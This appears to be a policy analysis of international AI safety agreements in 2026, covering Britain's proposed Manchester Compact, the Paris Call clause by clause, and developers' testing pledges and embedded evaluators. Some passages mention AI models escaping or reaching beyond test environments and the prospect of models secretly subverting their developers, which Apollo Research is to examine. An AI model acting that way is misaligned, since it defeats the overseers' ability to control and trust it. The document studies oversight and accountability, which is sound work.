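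Earlier attempts suggest how efforts to win governments' support can go wrong. The Bletchley conclusions of 2023 referred repeatedly to risk and safety. The final declaration of the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi used neither word and promised mainly growth and wider access to the technology, as CEPA, a research organisation on transatlantic policy, observed. By then, more countries had joined the discussions, with different aims.

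At the November 2025 Johannesburg summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global AI compact with effective human oversight and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Mohan (2025), in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*, reports that the United States boycotted the summit and objected to its declaration. An AI agreement made there would have left out the US government, which has the most influence over the leading developers.

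Burnham has tried to avoid that outcome by presenting Britain as an "honest broker". He told reporters in September 2026 that Britain was well placed to lead because of its relations with the European Union, the United States and China, and its institute's expertise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The next day he told the United Nations that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" to secure the transparency and access that governments needed (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*).

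His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed on principles and each country put them into effect at home. The comparison is encouraging about speed but less so about enforcement, because in 2008 most of these countries already had financial regulators with legal powers over banks. Most AI institutes have no such powers over developers, so agreeing on principles would not by itself enable them to enforce anything.

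The institute set out the technical case for the campaign in a letter dated 29 November 2026, which it published the next day at Burnham's request. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, described the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. They said the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which models build better models without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

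There the directors claimed only a lack of evidence that the techniques will work, which is different from evidence that they will fail. Foreign governments may still be somewhat wary of the letter, because the agreement it supports would enlarge the institute's own role. They can judge it better if the institute shares the tests behind it.

On the day the letter appeared, Burnham set out four principles, which he called guardrails:

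- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, especially in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third principle matters most to the institutes, because independent experts cannot check much without access to models. But it does not specify who these experts would be or whether a developer could turn them away. The experts might work for a national institute, a private auditor or a body that does not yet exist. The fourth principle is the easiest to accept and the hardest to test, because nearly every government and company already claims to want AI that serves the public.

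Burnham hopes leaders will agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles at their summit on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Downing Street's announcement did not say whether the compact would be legally binding. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait a year to act, and the institute was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026.

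Industry support is less certain than the publicity might suggest. On 28 November Burnham spoke to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were and what governments should do. The official account of the calls does not report that either man endorsed the compact. Hassabis might well support it, because Google DeepMind backed the institute at its launch and has since signed agreements with the British government. Amodei had recently proposed testing, auditing and independent evaluators in an essay, as IBTimes UK notes. Those ideas overlap with Burnham's third principle but do not commit Anthropic to a British-led agreement.

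### Why governments hold back

The alliance with Washington is the strongest restraint on many countries that might join, including Britain. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" the same week Burnham took his proposal to New York. According to a September 2026 analysis on the Armenian site mitk.am, a person familiar with the British government's thinking said it feared that signing formal agreements at that stage could alienate the White House. Britain, like the United States, had already declined to sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration.

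Caution also has risks. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in United Nations work on AI, warned in the same analysis that France, Canada and the European Union could push Britain aside. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain could strengthen its position by leading cooperation among these countries. But they value Britain's institute partly for its early access to American models, which Britain may endanger by joining agreements that Washington dislikes. Other governments also have less reason to follow Britain's lead if it always waits for Washington.

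Even allied governments care about sovereignty. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that depending on the United States or China for AI exposes a country to coercion, and says the US government has used its country's technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Relying on Britain for test results is a milder form of dependence, but a government that cannot repeat a test has to trust Britain's results and accept any delays or omissions Britain chooses. The think tank would prefer middle powers to pool money and develop frontier AI themselves. Such a programme could eventually give their institutes models to test, but it would also compete with the institutes for funds and skilled staff.

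China has its own reasons to distrust a British institute. In September 2026 a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. China may see an institute that receives those models early as part of the American system. Chinese agreement is possible, since China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but China may want access to technology in return for accepting outside checks.

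Governments also disagree about how much to regulate. In September all the G20 members, including Britain, China and Russia, endorsed a non-binding American text called the Carolina Principles. It advises governments to make rules sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for AI and consider the drawbacks of delaying useful products, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. It also calls for governments and companies to work more closely in vetting new technologies. A compact built on voluntary testing by existing institutes could fit within that text, but requiring a new international regulator would contradict it.

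G20 leaders were due to formally adopt the Carolina Principles at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December, so in early December the other leaders had not yet considered Burnham's proposals there. The setting was not promising, because the American hosts had cut the G20's 16 working groups to four and centred the agenda on deregulation, energy and technological innovation, as NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, adds disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable to the obstacles. If the leaders adopt the American text in Doral, Britain will start its presidency with a new G20 document that advises against AI regulators, and will have about eleven months to win agreement on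 a document of its own.

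## How to tell what a joint declaration commits its signatories to

Governments signed two joint texts on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, while Britain was preparing its own Manchester Compact. On 21 September, 22 leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. On 9 November, six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which relies partly on the institutes' Network. A reader has to go through each text clause by clause to know what its signatories have committed to, because the same text can contain both firm and vague promises.

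### Seven questions for each clause

1. Who must act? "We" can mean every signatory, the governments alone or the companies alone. If a task belongs to everyone, no single signatory is clearly at fault when nothing happens.
2. How strong is the verb? Signatories who "recognise" or "note" something are only recording a view. Those who "explore" or "consider" it promise to think about it, and those who "resolve" or "intend" to do it declare an aim. "Agree", "commit" and "undertake" are promises. Treaties and statutes normally use "shall". A qualifier such as "where appropriate" weakens any of these verbs, because it lets the signatory decide when the promise applies.
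3. What exactly must they do? An outsider should be able to see whether they have done it. Anyone can check whether a government has published a test result, but hardly anyone can check whether it has "promoted" safe AI.
4. By when? A signatory without a deadline can always claim to be still working on it.
5. Who checks? It may be an international secretariat, a regulator or an auditor. Often the signatories report on themselves.
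6. What follows a breach? The consequences range from a fine or expulsion down to bad publicity.
7. How does a signatory leave? Treaties often require written notice months ahead. A government that tires of a declaration can usually stop acting on it without telling anyone.

If a government promised to publish all its test results by 30 June each year and to let an outside auditor report any omissions, readers could answer the first five questions from that promise. They could not usefully answer any of them if the government instead "recognised the value of sharing results".

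Declarations mix statements of opinion with commitments to act. In one passage of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "recognise" that countries should consider a proportionate approach to regulation and "note the relevance" of cooperation on common principles. They then "resolve" to intensify their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI. Only "resolve" refers to future action, and the signatories qualify it with "as appropriate".

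A declaration's preamble (its opening paragraphs) should be read separately from the rest. It sets out shared beliefs, often in the declaration's boldest language, but rarely assigns anyone a task.

### Why a declaration is not a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs. A treaty differs from a political declaration in that the states meant it to create legal rights and duties. A document's title does not settle whether they did, since states have made binding agreements in exchanges of letters.

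A government cannot settle what a joint declaration commits it to by saying afterwards what it intended. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled on meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to bind his country in law, but the court looked at the commitments in the text he had signed and held that Bahrain was bound.

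Several features show that the Paris Call is a political commitment rather than a legal one. Chief executives and research groups signed it alongside presidents and prime ministers, and companies cannot be parties to a treaty. New supporters can add their names at any time without parliamentary ratification. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* calls it a "non-binding communiqué". The signatories use the word "commit" several times, which makes a broken promise more embarrassing but does not by itself create a legal duty.

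Governments nevertheless act as if signing has consequences, since they would otherwise have little reason to refuse. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration in favour of open and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain and the United States refused to sign, even though the declaration had no more legal force than the Bletchley text. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that a British spokesperson told Reuters Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest".

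Opponents, journalists and allies can quote a signed promise back at a government that breaks it, which can damage its reputation. The risk is greater when the promise is specific, because a minister can defend almost any policy as consistent with a vague one.

Being cited in later documents takes longer but can matter more. In the preamble of the Paris Call, the signatories list earlier efforts they see themselves as continuing, including the company commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit and the leaders' call of September 2026, which was then only seven weeks old. Diplomats can start a new negotiation from wording their leaders have already accepted, and a government that wants to retreat from that wording has to explain why.

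A declaration can also help officials who want money or a law from their own government. They can cite the leader's signature when they ask the finance ministry for funds, or copy a definition from the text into a draft bill. This influence is hard to prove. *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had announced C$2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 3 December, less than a month after Canada signed the Paris Call. But the money is for research on cyber defence, and the announcement came days after an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, which explains the timing at least as well as the declaration does.

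Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents of the Paris Call. He accepted that such statements signal a government's approach, but argued that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. His criticism concerns who checks compliance and what happens after a breach (the fifth and sixth questions). A declaration can fail on both even if it is well drafted on the first three.

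### Who signed the Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in person or by video. They included OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Reports disagree about the number of companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) and Libnanews (2026) give seven, which is the number that took part in the meeting. The number that signed is ten, as the list at the head of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) shows:

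- States: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Civil society: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French research institute.

At least three companies therefore signed without attending. The list also shows that Global News was wrong to count Japan among the governments endorsing the text. Both governments keep the text open to new supporters, so the totals may grow.

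Ten overstates the number of companies that matter for frontier models. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built. The promises about testing and shutting down the most capable models apply mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a lesser extent to Microsoft and Mistral.

Macron wrote that he had secured "commitments from everyone" on three priorities, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). "Everyone" describes the participants in the discussion better than the signatories, because the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but their countries are not on the list. The French presidency presented the text as the first to bring together company commitments on an international response to these risks. Companies had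 already made safety commitments in Seoul two years earlier, so the claim is true only in the narrow sense that companies and heads of government had not previously signed the same text.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The first three rows of this table follow the wording published by the Canadian government. The other five follow ABC Color's Spanish account, which is more reliable on who made each promise than on exactly how strongly it was worded.

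| Subject | Who must act | Strength of the promise | What they are to do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Policymakers, researchers and developers together | Firm on the framework; weak on the Network, whose role they only "recognize" | Agree on shared ways to evaluate frontier models and manage their risks, building on existing frameworks | Look for a published framework |
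| Public repository | All signatories | Firm on publishing; loose on what the repository contains | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public collection | Look for the repository, though it will not show what signatories held back |
| Safety standards | All signatories | Firm | Ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Ask which standards each authority has adopted |
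| Incident alerts | All signatories | Firm on better alerts; a new international mechanism is only for study | Warn of serious incidents early, including cyber-attacks and loss of control | Compare known incidents with any alerts that become public |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | Firm | Make it possible for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models | Ask the experts, if the developer names them |
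| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Firm | Set up ways to interrupt a model's operation | Difficult without access to the developer's systems |
| Whistleblower channels | States | Weaker; governments plan to open them | Provide secure, confidential ways to report systemic risks without fear of reprisals | See whether each government opens one |
| Liability | States | Firm, but only on clarifying | Clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders | Look for draft laws or official guidance |

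### Promises that states and developers share

The promise of a common framework is firmly worded, but it makes no single group responsible. Policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" it together, so each group can wait for the others. The framework's purpose is specific enough, because the signatories single out misuse in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over a model.

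The declaration gives the Network a smaller part than news summaries suggest. The signatories "recognize the role" that existing networks, including this one, "can play" in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible, whereas ABC Color reports that they will build the framework using the Network's work. The declaration's wording is useful political support, which an institute could quote in a budget request, but it does not give the Network money, assign it a task or oblige a government to adopt the methods its members agree on. The signatories also promise to reinforce technical cooperation, without saying who will cooperate with whom.

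The repository is easier to judge because readers can check in a year whether it exists. A standard format would let them compare one model's results with another's, which Global News suggests could help them get past the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models. The word "non-sensitive" is a problem, though, because the text gives no test for telling a real danger from an embarrassment. Developers have commercial reasons to call a bad result sensitive, and governments have security reasons, some of them good.

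The contents are also optional, since the repository "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Signatories could fill it with descriptions of methods, leave out every result that identifies a product, and still claim to have created it. But they would not have kept the promise they also made to publish their non-sensitive findings.

The promise on safety standards sounds like the toughest in the text, though its effect depends on what national authorities have done. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that are "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. Developers probably have to follow any strict standards an authority has adopted already, and the signatories have nothing to comply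 with if no authority has adopted or recognised any. The promise could still matter when an authority formally recognises a voluntary standard without making it law, because the companies that signed have promised to treat it as an obligation.

An AI institute may not count as a "competent national authority". Most institutes are not regulators, so a government would have to give its institute that role or name another body. The institute might instead serve as the third-party evaluator, if the authority and the developer both accept it.

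States and developers promise better early warnings and better reporting of incidents. BetaKit and ABC Color both treat early warning as a central commitment. For example, if an agent escaped from a test environment, its developer would clearly keep that commitment by telling the affected governments the same day. Much depends on the definition of a serious incident. ABC Color reports that the participants wanted common standards for assessing and reporting serious incidents, which implies that they did not yet have them. Until they do, two developers could handle the same event differently and both claim to have kept their word.

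A new international mechanism is further off, because the signatories agreed only to study creating one. Canada has been promoting a "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon said on 3 December that something had to be set up "very quickly". When reporters asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical, he replied that Canada was working with its allies, according to Karadeglija. The board could become the mechanism that the Paris signatories agreed to study, but nobody has announced that it will.

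### Promises that only developers make

Developers commit to telling the public about the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. "Known" is an important limit, because a company that tests little knows of fewer risks and has less to disclose. The promise of independent evaluation partly makes up for this by letting outsiders look for risks the company has missed.

BetaKit describes that promise more cautiously than the Élysée does, as permission for "some" independent testing. The experts must be independent and qualified but need not work for a government, so a developer could choose a private firm and turn away a national institute without obviously breaking the promise. The published accounts also do not mention how long before release the experts would get a model, or whether they would get a version without safeguards. An institute would have to negotiate both terms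 with each company.

A small change in wording can alter a duty, as with the shutdown promise. BetaKit reported that the companies had committed to "shutting down their systems when things go awry", but Stanciuc, ABC Color and Libnanews all describe a narrower commitment to have mechanisms for interrupting a model. A company could meet that commitment without ever using the mechanisms. The broader promise would require the signatories to agree on when a model must be shut down. Stanciuc reports that they set no shared risk limits, so each developer still decides whether to stop its own model.

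The mechanism still has some value, because a model that runs as thousands of copies across several data centres may be difficult to stop quickly unless its developer has prepared for it. An evaluator could ask the developer to demonstrate a shutdown, which would be better evidence than a written assurance.

Developers also promise to strengthen their internal oversight. This is their weakest commitment, because nearly any change to a company's committees would satisfy it. What developers promised in Paris is separate from how far companies have kept their own earlier pledges.

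### Promises that only states make

Whistleblower channels would give institutes information that they cannot get by testing a finished model. For example, an employee may know that a company ignored a warning or withheld a model from evaluators. Governments plan to provide secure and confidential channels so that insiders can report systemic risks without fear of reprisals.

A government can open a reporting channel, such as an encrypted mailbox, in weeks, but protecting an employee from dismissal or from a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement normally takes legislation. Several of the most important developers are American, and the United States did not sign. A Canadian or Norwegian channel could receive a report from an engineer in San Francisco but could do little to protect her job, because US law would matter most to her.

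The liability promise requires the least of governments in the short term but could change the most in the long term. Policymakers agree to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, to protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty. A government could pursue both aims by making developers strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. It could also cap damages, which would give companies certainty at the victims' expense. Either law would clarify responsibility, so readers cannot tell from the promise which approach the signatories will take.

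Canada's position shows why states' promises and companies' promises need separate scrutiny. Shortly before the Paris meeting, Carney announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, according to Global News. Canada and Cohere then signed the same declaration, in which Canada promises to clarify the liability of companies such as Cohere. Canada may do so fairly, but it now has a financial interest in the outcome.

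### Deadlines, breaches and withdrawal

The answers to the fourth, sixth and seventh questions are much the same for every clause. Libnanews points out that the Élysée's communiqué sets out no timetable for implementation and no system of sanctions. BetaKit says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. A signatory can leave by ceasing to comply or by asking to be removed from the list. According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power.

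Verification is a partial exception, because the promise on safety standards mentions national authorities and independent evaluators. The two official English copies differ slightly here. In the preamble of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits "and verification". Because this wording is in the preamble, it creates no duty in either version. A negotiator who later wanted to add inspections would still prefer the Élysée copy, because it records that the signatories had already accepted the need for verification.

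The lack of deadlines probably made it easier to gather ten companies and six states in one day, but it also leaves outsiders to choose a date for judging progress. The first anniversary, in November 2027, would be a fair date for the repository and the whistleblower channels, which need no new science. A common evaluation framework may reasonably take longer.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

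The same method yields far fewer commitments when applied to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories mostly ask others to act, so the answer to the first question is usually someone who did not sign and has made no promise. The signatories themselves would find the text almost as hard to breach, because they commit only to a position and can keep to it by repeating the request.

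The remaining questions then matter much less. A deadline or an inspector means little for a request unless the people making it also say what they will do if others refuse. Leaders who control a large market could, for instance, themselves commit to keeping untested models out of it, and readers could hold them to that.

Such a call can still help bring about a firmer text. The 22 leaders showed that a sizeable group of governments wanted more control over frontier models when Washington was hostile to worldwide regulation. The Paris signatories cited the call in November, and several of their clauses assign tasks to themselves, which the September call mostly did not do for its signatories. Canada signed both texts, but it is more answerable for the Paris commitments than for the September request.

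### Who was missing, and what it means for the institutes

Britain, Japan and the United States took part in the Paris meeting but were not among the six states that signed there, and none of them signed the September call. China did not sign the Paris Call, although it had signed the more general Paris declaration of 2025. Among developers, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list of signatories.

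These absences matter because the Paris signatories rely on the Network, and only two of its ten founding members, Canada and France, signed. The European Commission did not sign, although Finland and the Netherlands, both EU states, did. The New York Times' list of countries with institutes in May 2026 did not include Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain or Norway, so four of the six signatory states may have to depend on testers elsewhere.

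Britain and Japan offered their institutes' help but did not sign the declaration. Burnham proposed using the British institute's expertise and spoke of advancing international standards through the G20, according to Libnanews. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, cited the expertise of her country's institute and called for closer exchanges on assessing risks. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, which may help explain why Japan did not sign. Britain had its own G20 text to promote and was wary of offending Washington, but neither is confirmed as its reason for not signing.

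The British and Japanese institutes can therefore contribute to the common framework and the repository as they choose. If they send nothing, no signatory can accuse their governments of breaking a promise. Britain's absence would be a considerable loss, because its institute has tested models that most other institutes have never seen. Without its results, the repository would depend heavily on Canada, France and the companies.

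The British institute may also publish its proposed international standards before the Paris signatories agree on their framework. If the standards and the framework differ, smaller institutes will have to choose between them or spend scarce staff time on both. The Network could prevent this, since Britain, Canada and France all belong to it, but only if its members treat the two projects as one.

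Signing the declaration might have changed little about Britain's access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic promised evaluation by qualified independent experts, and the reported wording doesn't limit this to experts from signatory states, so the British institute could cite the promise in its next negotiation. Canada and France gained no promise from Google, while Britain already has one in its memorandum with Google DeepMind.

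The American absence is more serious for every institute outside the United States. The US government can still ask companies to withhold a model from foreign testers, as it did in September, without contradicting anything it has signed. If such a request conflicted with an American company's Paris promise, the company would probably follow its own government, because breaking the promise would bring only criticism.

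Governments that don't sign at first may still join later. The *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, an earlier text with a similar name, was launched at the same forum, the Paris Peace Forum, in 2018 and also drew support from both states and companies. The United States did not join at the launch but did in 2021. The call now has more than 1,200 supporters, including 80 states and over 700 companies. Those numbers measure support for a set of principles, not whether cyberspace became safer or how many supporters kept their word.

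Joining late would add few testing duties for Britain, because its institute already does much of what the signatories describe. The larger changes would be to whistleblower channels and liability, which the institute does not control and which would need decisions by ministers and Parliament.

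## What frontier developers have pledged and how far they have kept it

Several companies that signed the Paris Call had already made promises to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Leading developers added three more sets of commitments in the autumn of 2026: pledges to let evaluators work inside their offices, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Dumfries House Principles. Most of these texts include a promise about outside testing, but they differ on who may test, what they examine and who sees the results, so some are much more useful to a national institute than others.

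### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the law firm Crowell's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023). In the first of the eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit to testing through "internal and external red-teaming" for misuse, societal risks and national security threats, such as biological and cyber risks.

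A company can do the external testing part by hiring a private contractor. It does not have to give a government tester access to the model or give outside testers a minimum number of days with it.

It is less clear which models the commitments cover. The commitments on particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and several others as examples of that frontier. They cover nearly every leading model since July 2023 if the frontier is fixed at that date, but only a model more powerful than all its rivals if the frontier moves with each release. The list of examples supports the first reading, but no authority was responsible for deciding.

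The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so a change of president did not end them. Within days of the announcement, Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned that doing something "on paper" is very different from doing enough of it to reduce a serious risk (CNAS, 2023).

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

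Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, neither of which had joined the White House commitments. According to FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, the main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models and which severe risks it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the framework's thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

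This promise goes further than the White House text, because a company that keeps it might have to abandon a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate", and can choose those actors itself.

The Seoul promise on outside testing is weaker than the White House one. Signatories agree to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agree to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could meet this second commitment by saying that it involves none.

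The reference to home governments also limits what the British institute can ask for, because the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is that of the United States. Anthropic therefore does not appear to have broken either set of commitments when it kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers in September 2026, provided that someone outside the company had tested the model.

### What compliance scores measure

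The most detailed attempt to check compliance with the White House commitments is Wang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The researchers turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and applied it to the public disclosures of the 16 companies that had joined by then. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

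The percentages measure disclosure, so they can be too high or too low as a measure of conduct. A company that guards its weights well could still score zero for security if it publishes nothing for fear of helping thieves. A company could also score highly even if it ignores the excellent security policy it has published.

Some commitments are easier to check from public documents than others. The companies also promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, so a missing report breaks that promise. External red-teaming is harder to judge. A company may name its outside testers, but readers usually cannot tell how long the testers had, which version they saw or what findings the company left out.

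Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they keep their commitments. Their scoring encourages this because a company can raise its score by publishing more. But the scores date from 2025, before the incidents and pledges of autumn 2026, so they are a poor guide to how any company behaves now.

People tracking the Seoul commitments have mostly counted documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that 12 companies had published a safety framework, when 20 had joined the commitments. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025, and missing that clear deadline is stronger evidence of a broken promise than a low percentage on a rubric. But counting frameworks doesn't show whether the companies that published them follow them.

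Anthropic, which had published the first such framework in September 2023, welcomed the companies' safety plans in its statement on the Paris summit but argued that governments needed to enforce transparency about them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training, speak to staff and investigate why something went wrong. They can also check things a compliance score doesn't measure, such as whether a company's internal practices match its public claims.

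Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work directly. The choice was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the laboratory. Accenture may still do it well, but it could lose a client if it writes a critical report.

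The later agreement with METR is stronger. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three access levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At the lowest level, evaluators such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. However, Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, while a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

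On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers will study the inner workings of models and monitor training runs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms of the four, and they differ from METR's terms at Anthropic.

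| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six researchers | A team of six for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | For the first stage, selected models, saved versions from training, relevant data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them | Apollo publishes two reports |
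| What the company may ask to remove | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues working on the same risks | Apollo cannot publish what it learns this way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

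Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. METR can describe what Anthropic removed and comment on whether the removal was justified. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which they usually cannot tell when a national institute publishes nothing.

Apollo has also committed to testing specific claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers while working inside the company, and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Such claims can turn out to be false, unlike a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously.

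In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi praised OpenAI's choice of groups but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI said it was giving assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. On the published terms, the criticism is fair, and OpenAI has only partly kept the promise. It calls this a first phase, so it could still provide the rest.

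OpenAI's firing of three employees in October raised doubts about how freely its staff would talk to the evaluators. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and embedded evaluators learn much less if employees tell them only what is safe to say.

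Funding is also unsettled. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the same report, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Anthropic has discussed pilot projects with nonprofits that would use their own funds. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but small organisations would have to raise money for work that mostly benefits much richer companies.

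National institutes could gain from these arrangements, since they might find problems worth testing in a published METR report. But a developer with its own evaluators could tell a government that it already has independent scrutiny. Neither Amodei nor Altman promised to admit government testers, who are often the only people able to use classified information about weapons.

### What the White House Accord adds

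The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes companies that had made no pledge about embedded evaluators. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

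Under this wording, the outside auditor or evaluator only has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is an audit of the company's procedures, whereas a national institute usually tests the model. An auditor could confirm that a company's alarm for weapons questions works as designed without finding out whether the model can explain how to make a nerve agent. A good evaluator would examine both, but the company could keep its promise with an audit of procedures alone.

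In the accord, companies also pledge to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this pledge to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments. Read literally, "ensure" means that a single escape would break the pledge even if the company had followed every procedure, though the signatories probably meant something less strict.

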